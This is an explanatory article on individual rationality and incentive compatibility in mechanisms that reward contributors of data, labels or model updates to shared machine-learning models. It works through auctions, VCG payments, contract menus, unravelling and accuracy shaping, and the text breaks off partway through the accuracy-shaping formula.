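# Individual rationality and incentive compatibility in schemes that reward machine-learning contributors

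## What individual rationality and incentive compatibility require

Designers try to meet two conditions when they reward people or organisations for helping to train a shared machine-learning model. A scheme is individually rational (IR) if nobody loses by joining it, and incentive compatible (IC) if nobody gains by lying, cheating or withholding effort. Both conditions come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome.

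The simplest case has one contributor, one coordinator and one reward. The contributor supplies raw data, labels for data that someone else collected, computing time, or model updates, which are the changes to a model's parameters that result from training on private data. The coordinator sets the rules, combines the submissions and hands out the reward, which may be money, tokens or the finished model itself. The mechanism is the published rule that turns submissions into a model and rewards. In papers, the contributor is also called an agent, client, party or miner, and the coordinator is also called a server, principal or broker.

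Much of the literature concerns federated learning, in which many contributors train one model while keeping their raw data to themselves. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. The server sends out a starting model, each client trains it on local data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models into a new one. This repeats until the model is accurate enough. Google introduced the idea to improve keyboard predictions on phones (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025, *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*). The contributors can be millions of phones or a few dozen hospitals or banks. Either way, they use computing power and bandwidth and take on some privacy risk, so a coordinator who wants volunteers has to offer them enough in return to justify this.

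### Utility and the outside option

Write contributor $i$'s utility as

$$u_i = p_i + a_i - c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the payment (negative if the contributor pays a fee), $a_i$ is what the trained model is worth to the contributor, and $c_i$ is the cost of contributing. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, use this form. Individual rationality, which economists also call the participation constraint, is then

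$$u_i \ge v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the outside option, the best utility the contributor could get without joining. For anyone with data and a computer, that usually means training alone.

A small example shows why $v_i$ matters. Suppose a clinic values a model trained on $s$ batches of scans at $1 - 1/(s+1)$, so that each extra batch helps less than the one before, and each batch costs the clinic 0.04 to prepare. (This curve is a special case of the one Alkarmi and colleagues assume.) Working alone, the clinic does best with four batches. The model is then worth 0.80 and the batches cost 0.16, which leaves 0.64. If a coordinator offers the clinic a deal worth 0.30, the clinic should turn it down, because the deal is better than doing nothing but worse than working alone.

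That deal would nevertheless count as individually rational under the definitions in many surveys. Tu and colleagues define IR as non-negative utility, as do Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, require only that payment cover cost, with no separate term for the model's value to the contributor. A threshold of zero is reasonable for a freelance labeller or a phone owner who would never train a model alone, but it is too low for a hospital. Alkarmi and colleagues point out that requiring a contributor to do better than it would by training alone is always at least as strict as requiring non-negative utility, and that the two coincide only when the contributor has no meaningful way to train alone.

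The outside option also depends on who can use the finished model. If only members receive it, a clinic that stays out has only its own four batches. If the coordinator publishes it, the clinic can use it without joining, which raises $v_i$ and makes IR harder to satisfy. Alkarmi and colleagues assume that the coordinator can exclude non-members, while Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, treat the model as a public good that benefits every contributor regardless of effort.

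### On average, or every time

IR comes in three strengths, depending on how much the contributor knows when it compares $u_i$ with $v_i$. Ex ante IR requires $u_i \ge v_i$ on average, before anyone has learned any private information. Interim IR requires it on average once each contributor knows its own circumstances but not the others'. Ex post IR requires it in every case that can arise, after everything is known.

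Suppose a coordinator pays 12 tokens for labelling a batch of images if the finished model passes a test, and nothing if it fails. The model has an even chance of passing. Half of all batches are easy and cost the labeller 2 tokens' worth of effort, while the rest are hard and cost 8. The labeller's outside option is worth zero.

| Labeller's utility | Model passes | Model fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
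| Easy batch | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Hard batch | 4 | −8 | −2 |

Averaged over all four cells, the labeller gains 1 token, so the scheme is ex ante IR. It fails the interim condition because a labeller who opens a hard batch before signing up expects to lose 2 tokens. It also fails ex post, because a labeller whose model fails the test is not paid for the work. If a hard batch cost 5 tokens instead of 8, the interim condition would hold, with an expected gain of 1 token, but a labeller could still lose 5.

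A thesis chapter titled *Mechanism Design* notes that the interim version's guarantee of no expected loss assumes that the participant's beliefs about the others match the probabilities the designer used. A new contributor to an open network may have no well-formed beliefs about the others. When participants can withdraw also matters in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, describes a well-known scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that gets honest reports and efficient outcomes but leaves some people wishing to withdraw once they know their own situation. The scheme works only where participation is compulsory, whereas contributors to a training run can generally leave.

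### Free-riding and the forms of incentive compatibility

Five of the clinics could pool their data with no payments. If each supplies four batches, the shared model is trained on twenty and is worth about 0.95 to each clinic, or 0.79 after costs. Joining is individually rational because a clinic working alone gets only 0.64. But a clinic that supplies nothing while the other four carry on still gets a model worth 0.94, at no cost. Each clinic gains from preparing another batch only while the pool holds fewer than four, so the five together end up with four batches, the same number that one clinic would have gathered alone.

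Free-riding means benefiting from the shared model while contributing little or nothing. It gets worse when contributors hold different kinds of data. Procaccia and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who each mostly see a case that the other rarely sees. If the rare case makes up 1% of each one's data, a single labelled example from each covers both cases about 98% of the time. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice must keep labelling until the rare case turns up, which takes about a hundred examples on average. Neither can then do better by changing only their own contribution, so this wasteful arrangement is an equilibrium. The example also has an equilibrium that requires less labelling, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other instances even the best equilibrium can require arbitrarily more labelling than cooperation.

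Incentive compatibility is the condition that rules such deviations out. Let $b_i^*$ be the behaviour that the coordinator requests of contributor $i$, $b_i$ any alternative, and $b_{-i}$ what everyone else does. Then IC requires

$$u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } b_i.$$

The variants differ in what they assume about $b_{-i}$. Dominant-strategy IC, also called strategy-proofness, requires the inequality to hold whatever the others do. Nash IC requires it to hold only when all the others follow the request. Bayesian IC also assumes that the others comply, but the contributor knows only the probability distribution of their private information, and the inequality has to hold on average over that distribution.

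*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), illustrates the gap between the variants with a seller and a buyer. The object for sale, which could be a dataset, is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, each with even odds. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between. This plan is not incentive compatible, because a seller with a true value of $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80.

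Myerson fixes the plan by making it riskier for a trader to pretend not to be eager. When exactly one trader reports being eager to deal, trade now happens only five times in six, at $20 if the eager one is the seller and at $80 if it is the buyer. Two eager traders still always deal at $50. Honesty and lying both earn the low-value seller $33.33 on average, so honesty is a best response and the plan is Bayesian IC. It is not dominant-strategy IC, because a seller who knew that the buyer had reported $100 would earn $50 by being honest and an expected $66.67 by lying. The guarantee therefore depends on the traders reporting separately and in confidence, a condition that the term "incentive compatible" does not convey on its own.

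*Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) notes that earlier collaborative training schemes offer Nash stability, a weaker form of incentive compatibility, but rarely dominant-strategy guarantees. Nash stability may be enough among ten hospitals with contracts and reputations. It is much less useful in an open network, where some participants are sure to be cheating already, because it assumes that everyone else is honest.

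### Four things a contributor can hide

Myerson distinguishes between information that others cannot see and actions that others cannot monitor. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. A plan is incentive-compatible in Myerson's full sense if people do best by reporting their information honestly and following the plan's instructions. In machine learning, a contributor may hide four things.

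One thing only the contributor knows is what an hour of its labelling or computing costs. If the coordinator pays according to stated costs, contributors can profit by overstating them. To get honest answers, the coordinator must give low-cost contributors an extra payment, called the information rent.

Contributors can also hold back data or effort. For example, a labeller can glance at images and guess, or a hospital can train on a tenth of its records and let the other members make up the difference.

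Contributors can also falsify the data itself. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025), a contributor who holds one dataset may submit a different one, and may tailor the fake to what the real one contains. The paper's mechanism has to reward honesty over lying and also reward more data over less. Either is easy to achieve separately. A flat fee removes any gain from lying but also any gain from collecting more data, while a fee per record lets contributors profit by inventing records. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) considers a similar problem with model updates, which contributors may distort for their own benefit. It also notes that a textbook remedy, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments (which charge each participant for the loss its presence causes the others), needs a central server that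 collects everyone's true updates to compute the charges.

Last, the contributor may never have done the computation. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe "plain" free-riders, who return the model they received unchanged, and "disguised" ones, who add a little noise first. Others submit the difference between two successive versions of the shared model as their own work. Training usually converges anyway, which makes the deception harder to notice, but the shared model ends up worse.

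Papers that call a mechanism incentive compatible often address only one kind of strategic behavior. The surveys by Tu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues define IC as truthful reporting of contributed resources and cost types, which leaves out whether the data are real. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) finds the same gaps in earlier work. One scheme accounts for contributors misstating their costs but not their data, and several others reward data collection but assume that contributors will report what they collect truthfully.

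Procaccia and colleagues prove that their own mechanism is strategy-proof, but the result covers only contributors' reports about their data. Each contributor reports what kind of data it has, and the coordinator assigns it a number of samples and pays it the cost of those samples. Because its costs are refunded in full, a contributor cares only about whether the final model is accurate enough on its own data, and misreporting those data can only put that accuracy at risk. The coordinator must already know the cost per sample and be able to make contributors deliver the samples it assigns. If it had to ask for the costs, every contributor would have reason to overstate them.

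Some papers secure IR without addressing IC. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026), each client stays only if the shared model beats its local one on its own validation data, and the server adjusts the weight of each client's update to keep as many clients as possible. The server relies on each client to report the threshold the shared model must meet. A client could presumably exaggerate its threshold to shift the model in its favor, but Yashwanth and colleagues state that they assume truthful reports.

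### Where the concepts come from, and what they cost

The framework comes from Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, in its dominant-strategy form, and showed that in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that also satisfies the participation constraint can guarantee an efficient outcome.

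Myerson and several others then independently found the revelation principle, which made the search for good mechanisms manageable. It states that whatever outcome a mechanism produces in equilibrium, some mechanism in which people report the truth can produce too. To prove this, suppose contributors shade their reports in some predictable way. The coordinator now asks them for the truth instead, works out the shaded report that would have served each contributor best, and feeds it into the old scheme. Lying under the new rule would amount to sending the old scheme a different message, which no contributor wanted to do in equilibrium. Honesty is therefore optimal, and the outcome is unchanged. Myerson extended the result to hidden actions as well as hidden information.

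Theoretical papers mostly study schemes with truthful reports because, by the revelation principle, if no such scheme reaches a goal, no other scheme does either. The principle shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, and other, worse equilibria may also exist. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a simple two-sided auction with infinitely many equilibria, ranging from as efficient as incentives allow to worthless. The principle also assumes that participants calculate their best strategy without error.

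A further constraint is budget balance, which requires that a mechanism's payments not exceed the money it takes in or, in the strict version, that the two be equal. Tu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for staying within a given budget. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each have a private value drawn from a continuous range, no mechanism can be efficient, budget balanced, Bayesian IC and interim IR at the same time. Myerson's repaired plan keeps honesty, voluntary participation and a balanced budget, but one time in twelve it blocks a trade that would have helped both sides. A sponsor willing to lose money can get around the theorem, so it matters who funds a reward scheme and for how long.

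### Four ways to check a guarantee

Only a proof can cover every deviation at once, and even a proof covers only the deviations that the model includes. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that under one of the mechanisms they study, every contributor does at least as well as it would alone. They assume that nobody's data harm anyone else's model, that at least three contributors benefit from each one's data, and that nobody's best choice is to give nothing or everything. When they allow harmful data, the guarantee fails for exactly those contributors whose data do the others more harm than good.

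Simulation replaces the algebra with programmed contributors, and it works best for finding counterexamples. The same paper simulates three contributors whose payments follow the Shapley value, a contributor's average addition to the group's total over all orders of joining. In some runs a contributor is worse off than it would be alone, even though everybody's data are useful to everybody else. One such case disproves a general claim, but even a thousand runs without one would not prove it, because simulated contributors use only the strategies programmed into them.

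Unlike the other two methods, experiments with people test whether participants notice when a lie would be profitable, and whether they believe that honesty is the better strategy when it is. An experimenter who assigns the costs can also calculate each person's utility exactly. But the experiments are artificial, with small stakes, short sessions, and subjects who may have little in common with a hospital or a professional operator of graphics processors.

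Schemes that have paid real contributors show how inventive people can be when they have something to gain or lose, including by cheating in ways that no theorist had listed. The record of these schemes can show that a guarantee failed, but it is much weaker evidence that one held, because outsiders rarely see contributors' costs or outside options, the people who lost money may already have left, and successful cheating leaves few traces.

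## Proofs for auctions and contracts in which contributors report their costs

Four labelling firms can each produce a batch of labelled images, at costs of 3, 5, 8 and 12. The batches are equally good, and only the firm producing a batch knows its cost. A coordinator who needs two batches runs a reverse auction, in which sellers bid and the lowest bids win. The coordinator pays each winner the lowest losing bid. If all four firms bid their true costs, those with costs of 3 and 5 win and receive 8 each.

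We can prove that this auction is IC by holding the other bids fixed and checking every bid one firm could make. The firm with a cost of 5 faces bids of 3, 8 and 12. Any bid below 8 wins, and the payment is 8 whether the firm bids 1, 5 or 7.99, so it gains 3. Any bid above 8 loses and gains nothing, so the firm cannot do better than bidding its true cost. The firm with a cost of 8 could win only by bidding below 5. The lowest losing bid would then be 5, so the firm would be paid 5 and lose 3.

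The same argument works for any numbers. Let $t$ be the second-lowest of the other firms' bids. A firm with cost $c$ gains $t - c$ if it bids below $t$ and zero if it bids above. It therefore wants to win exactly when $c < t$, and an honest bid achieves that. The firm's own bid has no effect on $t$, and the argument doesn't assume that the other firms are honest, so the auction is dominant-strategy IC. It is also ex post IR, because an honest winner is paid at least its cost and the losers do no work.

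If the coordinator paid each winner its own bid, honest bids would reduce the total from 16 to 3 + 5 = 8, but honest winners would earn nothing, so firms have a reason to bid above their costs. A firm with a cost of 5 that expects the next bid to be 8 will ask for 7.99, and if the firm with a cost of 3 does the same, the coordinator pays almost 16 anyway. Firms can also guess wrong. If the firm with a cost of 5 asks for 8.50, the work goes to the firm with a cost of 8, and the two batches cost 3 more to produce. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, makes the same point about ordinary sales, where a buyer who must pay its own bid does best to bid just above the second-highest bid, which it may not know.

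If the coordinator has a budget of only 14, capping each payment at 7 would work for these four firms but would break IR in other cases. For example, a firm with a cost of 7.50 that came second would win, be paid 7 and lose 0.50. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) solves this problem by changing who wins as well as what they are paid. Its rule is for buying personal data, where each seller's cost depends on how many others sell, but it also works with fixed costs. The coordinator sorts the bids and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest bid is at most $B/k$, where $B$ is the budget. It buys from those $k$ sellers and pays each of them the smaller of $B/k$ and the next bid.

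Here 5 is below 14/2 = 7, but 8 is above 14/3 ≈ 4.67, so the coordinator buys two batches at 7 each. The firm with a cost of 5 wins with any bid up to 7 and always receives 7, so it still gains nothing by lying. However, the coordinator may not get both batches. With costs of 3, 7.50, 8 and 12, it buys only one, although the cheapest two would cost just 10.50 to produce.

### Threshold payments and VCG

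Both auctions follow a general rule. Nisan proves that when each contributor has one private number and losers receive nothing, an auction is IC if and only if selection is monotone and each winner receives its threshold. Selection is monotone if a winner who lowers its bid still wins. A winner's threshold is the highest bid with which it would still have won.

An auction that a firm wins with a bid of 5 but loses with a bid of 4 shows why selection must be monotone. If honesty is optimal for a firm with a cost of 5, that bid must pay at least 5. A firm with a cost of 4 would then gain at least 1 by bidding 5, but nothing by bidding honestly.

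The threshold requirement has a similar proof. Suppose a firm wins with any bid up to 8 but is paid only 7. If its cost is 7.50, an honest bid wins but loses it 0.50, so it will bid 9 to avoid winning. If the payment is 9 instead, a firm with a cost of 8.50 can bid 7 and gain 0.50. The rule for choosing winners therefore fixes the payments, and the coordinator cannot spend less by changing only the payment formula.

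The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to contributors with more than one private number, such as a hospital that offers several datasets at different costs. The coordinator chooses the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total reported value, counting costs as negative values, and pays contributor $i$

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*) - \max_{a \text{ without } i} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a).$$

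This is the difference that $i$'s participation makes to everyone else. Without the firm whose cost is 5, the others would have to spend 3 + 8 = 11 to produce two batches. With it, they spend 3, so the firm is paid 11 − 3 = 8, as before.

Adding $i$'s own value to this payment gives the total value for everyone, minus a term that $i$'s report cannot change. Contributor $i$ therefore wants the outcome with the highest true total, and an honest report leads the coordinator to choose it. IR holds because the coordinator could always have left $i$ out, so the total with $i$ is never lower than the total without $i$. The argument requires the coordinator to find the best outcome exactly, which can be computationally infeasible when there are many possible combinations.

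### A contract menu and the information rent

An auction needs competing bidders, but when there is only one contributor, a coordinator can offer a menu of contracts and learn the contributor's cost from the one it chooses. Suppose $q$ units of data are worth $12\sqrt{q}$ to the coordinator, and the contributor's cost per unit is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The contributor gets zero if it doesn't contribute.

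If the coordinator knew the contributor's unit cost, it would buy data until the next unit was worth what it cost to produce. The marginal value is $6/\sqrt{q}$, so it would buy 36 units at a unit cost of 1, or 9 units at a unit cost of 2. It would pay 36 for the 36 units or 18 for the 9 units, just covering the contributor's costs.

If the coordinator offers those two contracts as a menu, a low-cost contributor will pretend to have high costs, because it earns 9 by supplying 9 units for 18 and nothing by supplying 36 units for 36. Raising the larger payment to 45 would prevent this, but the coordinator does better by also shrinking the smaller contract, because the low-cost contributor's gain from pretending equals the number of units in that contract. Each unit that the coordinator plans to buy from a high-cost contributor therefore costs it 2 in production and 1 in extra payment to a low-cost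 one. Setting $6/\sqrt{q}$ equal to this total of 3 gives $q = 4$, so the best menu offers 40 for 36 units or 8 for 4 units.

| Contributor's gain | 36 units for 40 | 4 units for 8 | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Unit cost 2 | −32 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows all four constraints. Both types do at least as well with their intended contract as with none, which is IR, and neither gains by taking the other's, which is IC. The low-cost contributor is indifferent between the two contracts, so the proof assumes that it picks the intended one. Paying it one cent more under that contract would make it strictly prefer it. The low-cost contributor's gain of 4 is its information rent, and the high-cost contributor earns none.

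The coordinator earns 24 on average from this menu, compared with 22.50 if it had kept the smaller contract at 9 units and 27 if it could see costs. Of the 3 it loses to hidden information, 2 goes to contributors as rent (a payment of 4, half of the time) and 1 is wasted because a high-cost contributor supplies too little. If the coordinator is wrong that high and low costs are equally likely, the menu is no longer the most profitable, but the entries in the table don't change, so IR and IC still hold.

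### VCG payments for shared data

In federated learning, contributors can misreport their data as well as their costs. *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts VCG to this problem. Each contributor trains on its real dataset or an altered one, and values the shared model by how much more accurate it is than the contributor's own. The server pays each contributor the amount by which its update raises the others' valuations. To calculate this, the server recombines the updates once per contributor, without that contributor's update.

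As in ordinary VCG, each contributor's utility equals the total benefit minus a term that it cannot influence. But the server does not search for the best set of contributors, which could mean evaluating $2^n$ models for $n$ contributors. The proof instead assumes that altered data never make the shared model more accurate on average. Ji and colleagues test this assumption by adding noise to the handwritten-digit images of one of five contributors. Accuracy mostly falls as the noise increases, but at 10% noise the contributor's utility rises slightly, which they attribute to noise preventing overfitting. They argue that data which improve the model are high-quality. That may satisfy a coordinator who only wants accuracy, but honesty was not quite the contributor's best strategy in this test.

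A bigger gap is that their utility function omits the cost of contributing. If the five clinics from the previous section each supplied four batches at a cost of 0.16, VCG would pay each clinic about 0.045. A clinic that supplied nothing but still received the model would lose that payment and about 0.011 in model quality, but save 0.16. The IC result therefore applies only to clinics that already have their data ready.

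VCG also does not account for groups breaking away. The core is the set of ways to divide the total benefit so that no group of contributors could do better by leaving with the server. Ji and colleagues look for the division in the core that is closest to VCG's. Because extra data sometimes make a model worse, the core can be empty, so they relax it by assuming that a group loses some amount $\epsilon$ if it leaves. This weakens IC. They prove that a contributor's regret, the most it could gain by submitting false data, is at most the VCG payment minus the actual payment, plus $\epsilon$. An exact solution again requires $2^n$ models, so they check a random sample of groups and accept a small probability that a group outside the sample would want to leave.

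### Contracts that pay in model quality

Coordinators without money can offer better or worse versions of the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Paid with Models*, design menus in which each option pairs a quantity of data with a reward of this kind. The coordinator knows the number of contributors and the probability of each cost level, but not the actual mix. It therefore cannot know in advance how good the final model will be, or promise anyone a fixed accuracy. For a contributor of type $i$ with unit cost $c_i$, data requirement $m_i$ and model reward $r_i$, the constraints are

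$$E[v(r_i)] - c_i m_i \ge f_i \quad \text{and} \quad E[v(r_i)] - c_i m_i \ge E[v(r_j)] - c_i m_j,$$

where $v$ converts accuracy into money and $f_i$ is what the contributor could earn by training alone. In one example, a perfect model is worth 100 and unit costs are 0.02 or 0.01. A high-cost contributor working alone would use about 716 units of data to train a model worth 69.6, and a low-cost one about 1,149 units for a model worth 75.6. After data costs, that leaves them with about 55.3 and 64.1, so the two types have different outside options and the menu must match both.

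The solution resembles the cash menu. Contributors with the highest costs break even, while those with lower costs supply at least as much data and receive at least as good a model. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so a coordinator who could see costs would give everyone the best version and require more data in return. When costs are hidden, the coordinator may give high-cost contributors a worse model only to stop low-cost contributors from choosing the same contract. If most contributors are likely to have high costs, the coordinator may do best to offer everyone the same contract.

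These guarantees are weaker than those of the cash menu because they hold only on average over the possible mixes of contributors. The highest-cost contributors expect exactly what they could earn alone. If the contracts differ between types, the final model's quality depends on the mix, and an unlucky mix can leave these contributors worse off than they would be alone.

Wang and colleagues also argue that small players can gain even when some contributors have far lower costs. In their simulation, a contributor with a unit cost of 0.5 (500 times the lowest) supplies 104.3 units of data and receives a model worth 52.2. The data costs it about 52.15, so it only breaks even, as their theorem requires, but it does get a model that it could not have afforded to train alone.

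### Unravelling

Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, show how a scheme can collapse when contributors declare the quality of their own data. They measure quality by $\theta_j$, the largest gap, across all candidate models, between a model's error on contributor $j$'s data and its error on the data everyone cares about. A lower $\theta_j$ means better data. The pool's quality $\vartheta$ is the average of its members' $\theta_j$, weighted by how many samples each supplies.

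If data quality were public, the best scheme would admit everyone, take samples only from those with the best data, and give everyone the model. But among those who supply samples, the coordinator has to ask less of those with better data, because they have less to gain from the pool and would otherwise train alone.

When quality is private, this gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate. All of them claim the best possible quality, and the coordinator asks each for the number of samples that would leave a contributor of that quality just willing to stay. Substituting these claims into the paper's utility function shows that contributor $j$'s actual gain from staying is

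$$2a(\theta_j - \vartheta),$$

where $a$ is the weight it puts on accuracy. Anyone whose data are better than the pool's average therefore does better alone. With three contributors at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the average is 0.02 and the first one leaves. The average worsens to 0.025, the second one leaves, and only the contributor with the worst data remains. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, the pool contains either that contributor alone or nobody. They compare this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot judge quality offer an average price and drive the owners of good cars away.

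One remedy is VCG, which rewards contributors for their effect on everyone else. But Capitaine and colleagues show that some of the transfers it requires cannot be made without money, and many collaborations have no money to distribute.

Their other remedy is to test the data instead of relying on declarations. The coordinator asks each contributor for a small number of samples, compares them with a few reference samples from the target data, and uses the estimated quality to decide how many more to request. The coordinator errs on the side of requesting too few, because requesting too many could drive a contributor away. Full participation is then a Nash equilibrium with high probability.

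The test assumes that all contributors make the same trade-off between accuracy and sampling costs. It also assumes that they submit real samples, so it doesn't protect against fabricated data. It does not stop a group from leaving together, and there may be other equilibria with less participation.

### Limits set by the budget

VCG paid the labelling firms 16 for work that cost them 8, and someone has to provide the difference. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only VCG payments achieve both efficiency and dominant-strategy IC. Their proof allowed participants to have any preferences, and Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to more restricted sets of preferences. Since VCG payments do not balance in general, a coordinator who needs a balanced budget usually has to give up either efficiency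 or dominant-strategy IC.

Suppose that three clinics value a shared model at 5, 4 and 3, and that training it costs 10. The total value is 12, so they should train it. VCG charges each clinic the part of the cost that the other two clinics' values do not cover, which comes to 3, 2 and 1. The fees raise 6, and the remaining 4 must come from a sponsor. Nisan shows that no mechanism that is efficient, dominant-strategy IC and ex post IR can avoid such a shortfall.

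Requiring only Bayesian IC does not solve the problem either, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows for a single buyer and seller. If a dataset is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a developer, VCG charges the developer 40 and pays the owner 60, so the trade needs a subsidy of 20.

In markets for ordinary goods, the loss of efficiency shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join, but for public goods, such as a model that anyone can download, it grows with the number of participants. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when two traders each own a different asset, the impossibility can be overcome if the assets are worth more together than separately. This might apply to two hospitals with complementary records, although the result concerns assets that change hands, whereas data can be copied.

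### When private information affects others

The auction proofs assume that each contributor knows what every outcome is worth to it. In collaborative training, the value of joining often depends on the quality of other contributors' data, which only those contributors know. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that this interdependence can make efficiency impossible even under Bayesian IC. An efficient mechanism can exist under a monotonicity condition if each participant's private information is a single number, but exists only in special cases if that information has several dimensions.

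Suppose two hospitals are equally willing to join at any given payment, but only one has scans that would fill gaps in the other members' data. The coordinator wants to treat them differently, but both hospitals rank every combination of role and payment in the same way, so no menu gives them a reason to choose differently. The coordinator could separate them by paying according to the scans' measured effect on the finished model, but would then be relying on a measurement instead of a report.

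This also qualifies the VCG remedy for unravelling. VCG makes honesty optimal if payments reflect what the others actually gain. If the coordinator calculates those gains from declared quality, a contributor can increase its payment by claiming to have better data. Economists have extended VCG to cases where each participant's information is a single number, but Chung and Ely (2019) note that these extensions have not been shown to be as robust as the original.

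A contributor's reported cost can also reveal information about its data. Ghosh and Roth study a setting in which a hospital already knows whether each of $n$ patients has some condition, and an analyst wants to estimate how many do. Patients can lie about how much they value their privacy, but not about the condition. The analyst promises differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each possible result, and pays patients for the privacy they lose. If a visit to an oncologist makes someone demand a higher price, the demand reveals medical information, so the scheme must also protect that information and pay for the privacy lost by revealing it.

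Ghosh and Roth prove that if privacy costs can be arbitrarily high, no IR scheme in which people report their costs can protect the privacy of those costs and also guarantee an error below $n/2$. Always guessing $n/2$ already guarantees an error of at most $n/2$. Any better guarantee requires a total privacy loss of at least $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$, whatever people's costs are, so IR requires the analyst to pay at least 0.29 times the lowest cost per unit of privacy. But the analyst sees the total payment, so differential privacy applies to it too, and any payment that is possible under one set of costs must be possible under every other set. Because costs can be arbitrarily high, every finite payment is too low for some set of costs and would violate IR there.

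Capping the costs that people may report avoids the theorem but biases the estimate. Anyone whose cost exceeds the cap will stay out, and those people may be the most likely to have the condition. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) instead proposes compensating people for what their reported costs reveal about their data. This mechanism is IR and produces accurate statistics, but it is only Bayesian IC.

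## Proofs for schemes that reward contributors with a better model

Rewarding contributors with model quality instead of money suits groups that want the model more than a profit. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) includes hospitals and archives digitising old manuscripts among its examples.

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, work out how much data a coordinator can collect this way. They assume that all contributors want the same model, that every data point is equally useful, and that the coordinator receives the data and can count it. A contributor that trains alone on $m$ points has utility

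$$u(m) = a(m) - cm,$$

where $a(m)$ is the model's accuracy and $c$ is the cost of each point. Extra data never reduces accuracy, but each point helps less than the one before. In their running example, $a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$ (or zero where this is negative), where $a_{opt}$ is the best accuracy that any amount of data could achieve and $k$ measures the difficulty of the task.

Suppose that $a_{opt}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 1 and each point costs 0.000001. With $m$ points, one more raises accuracy by about $m^{-3/2}$, which equals the cost of a point when $m$ = 10,000. A contributor working alone therefore collects 10,000 points at a cost of 0.01, trains a model with an accuracy of 0.93, and has a utility of 0.92.

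More generally, the best utility from working alone is $a_{opt} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$. This reaches zero at a cost of $a_{opt}^3/27k$ per point, or about 0.032 in the example, and nobody trains alone at higher costs. (The paper prints $a_{opt}^3/3k$, which appears to be a slip.)

Karimireddy and colleagues call a scheme IR if each contributor's model is at least as accurate as one trained only on the data it supplied. This condition leads to the same guarantee as comparing joining with the best outside option, although it looks weaker. A contributor can always choose to supply 10,000 points and must then receive an accuracy of at least 0.93, so it can secure 0.92.

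### Giving everyone the full model

Ordinary federated learning gives every contributor the model trained on everyone's data. This is IR, because more data never makes the model worse, but it encourages free-riding, as in the earlier example of the five clinics. Ten equal contributors collect 10,000 data points in total, the same number that one would collect alone.

If costs differ, only the contributor with the lowest cost collects any data. Suppose one contributor has a cost of 0.000001 per point and nine others have twice that cost. Each of the nine would collect about 6,300 points alone. But the first contributor already supplies 10,000, so another point is worth less to them than it costs, and they collect none. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this result for any accuracy curve with diminishing returns. They warn that a law requiring makers of self-driving cars to share their data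 could lead the makers to collect less of it. If a task is too expensive for any one contributor, nobody collects data even with pooling.

The free-riders do well in the example with unequal costs, getting a utility of 0.93, while the contributor doing all the work gets 0.92, the same as it would alone. But the free-riders miss the benefit of a larger pool. Ten equal contributors would maximise their combined utility by collecting about 46,400 points in total, which would give each of them a utility of about 0.936.

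### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, accuracy shaping, makes the accuracy $A_i$ that contributor $i$ receives depend on how much data it supplies:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a(\text{all data}) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

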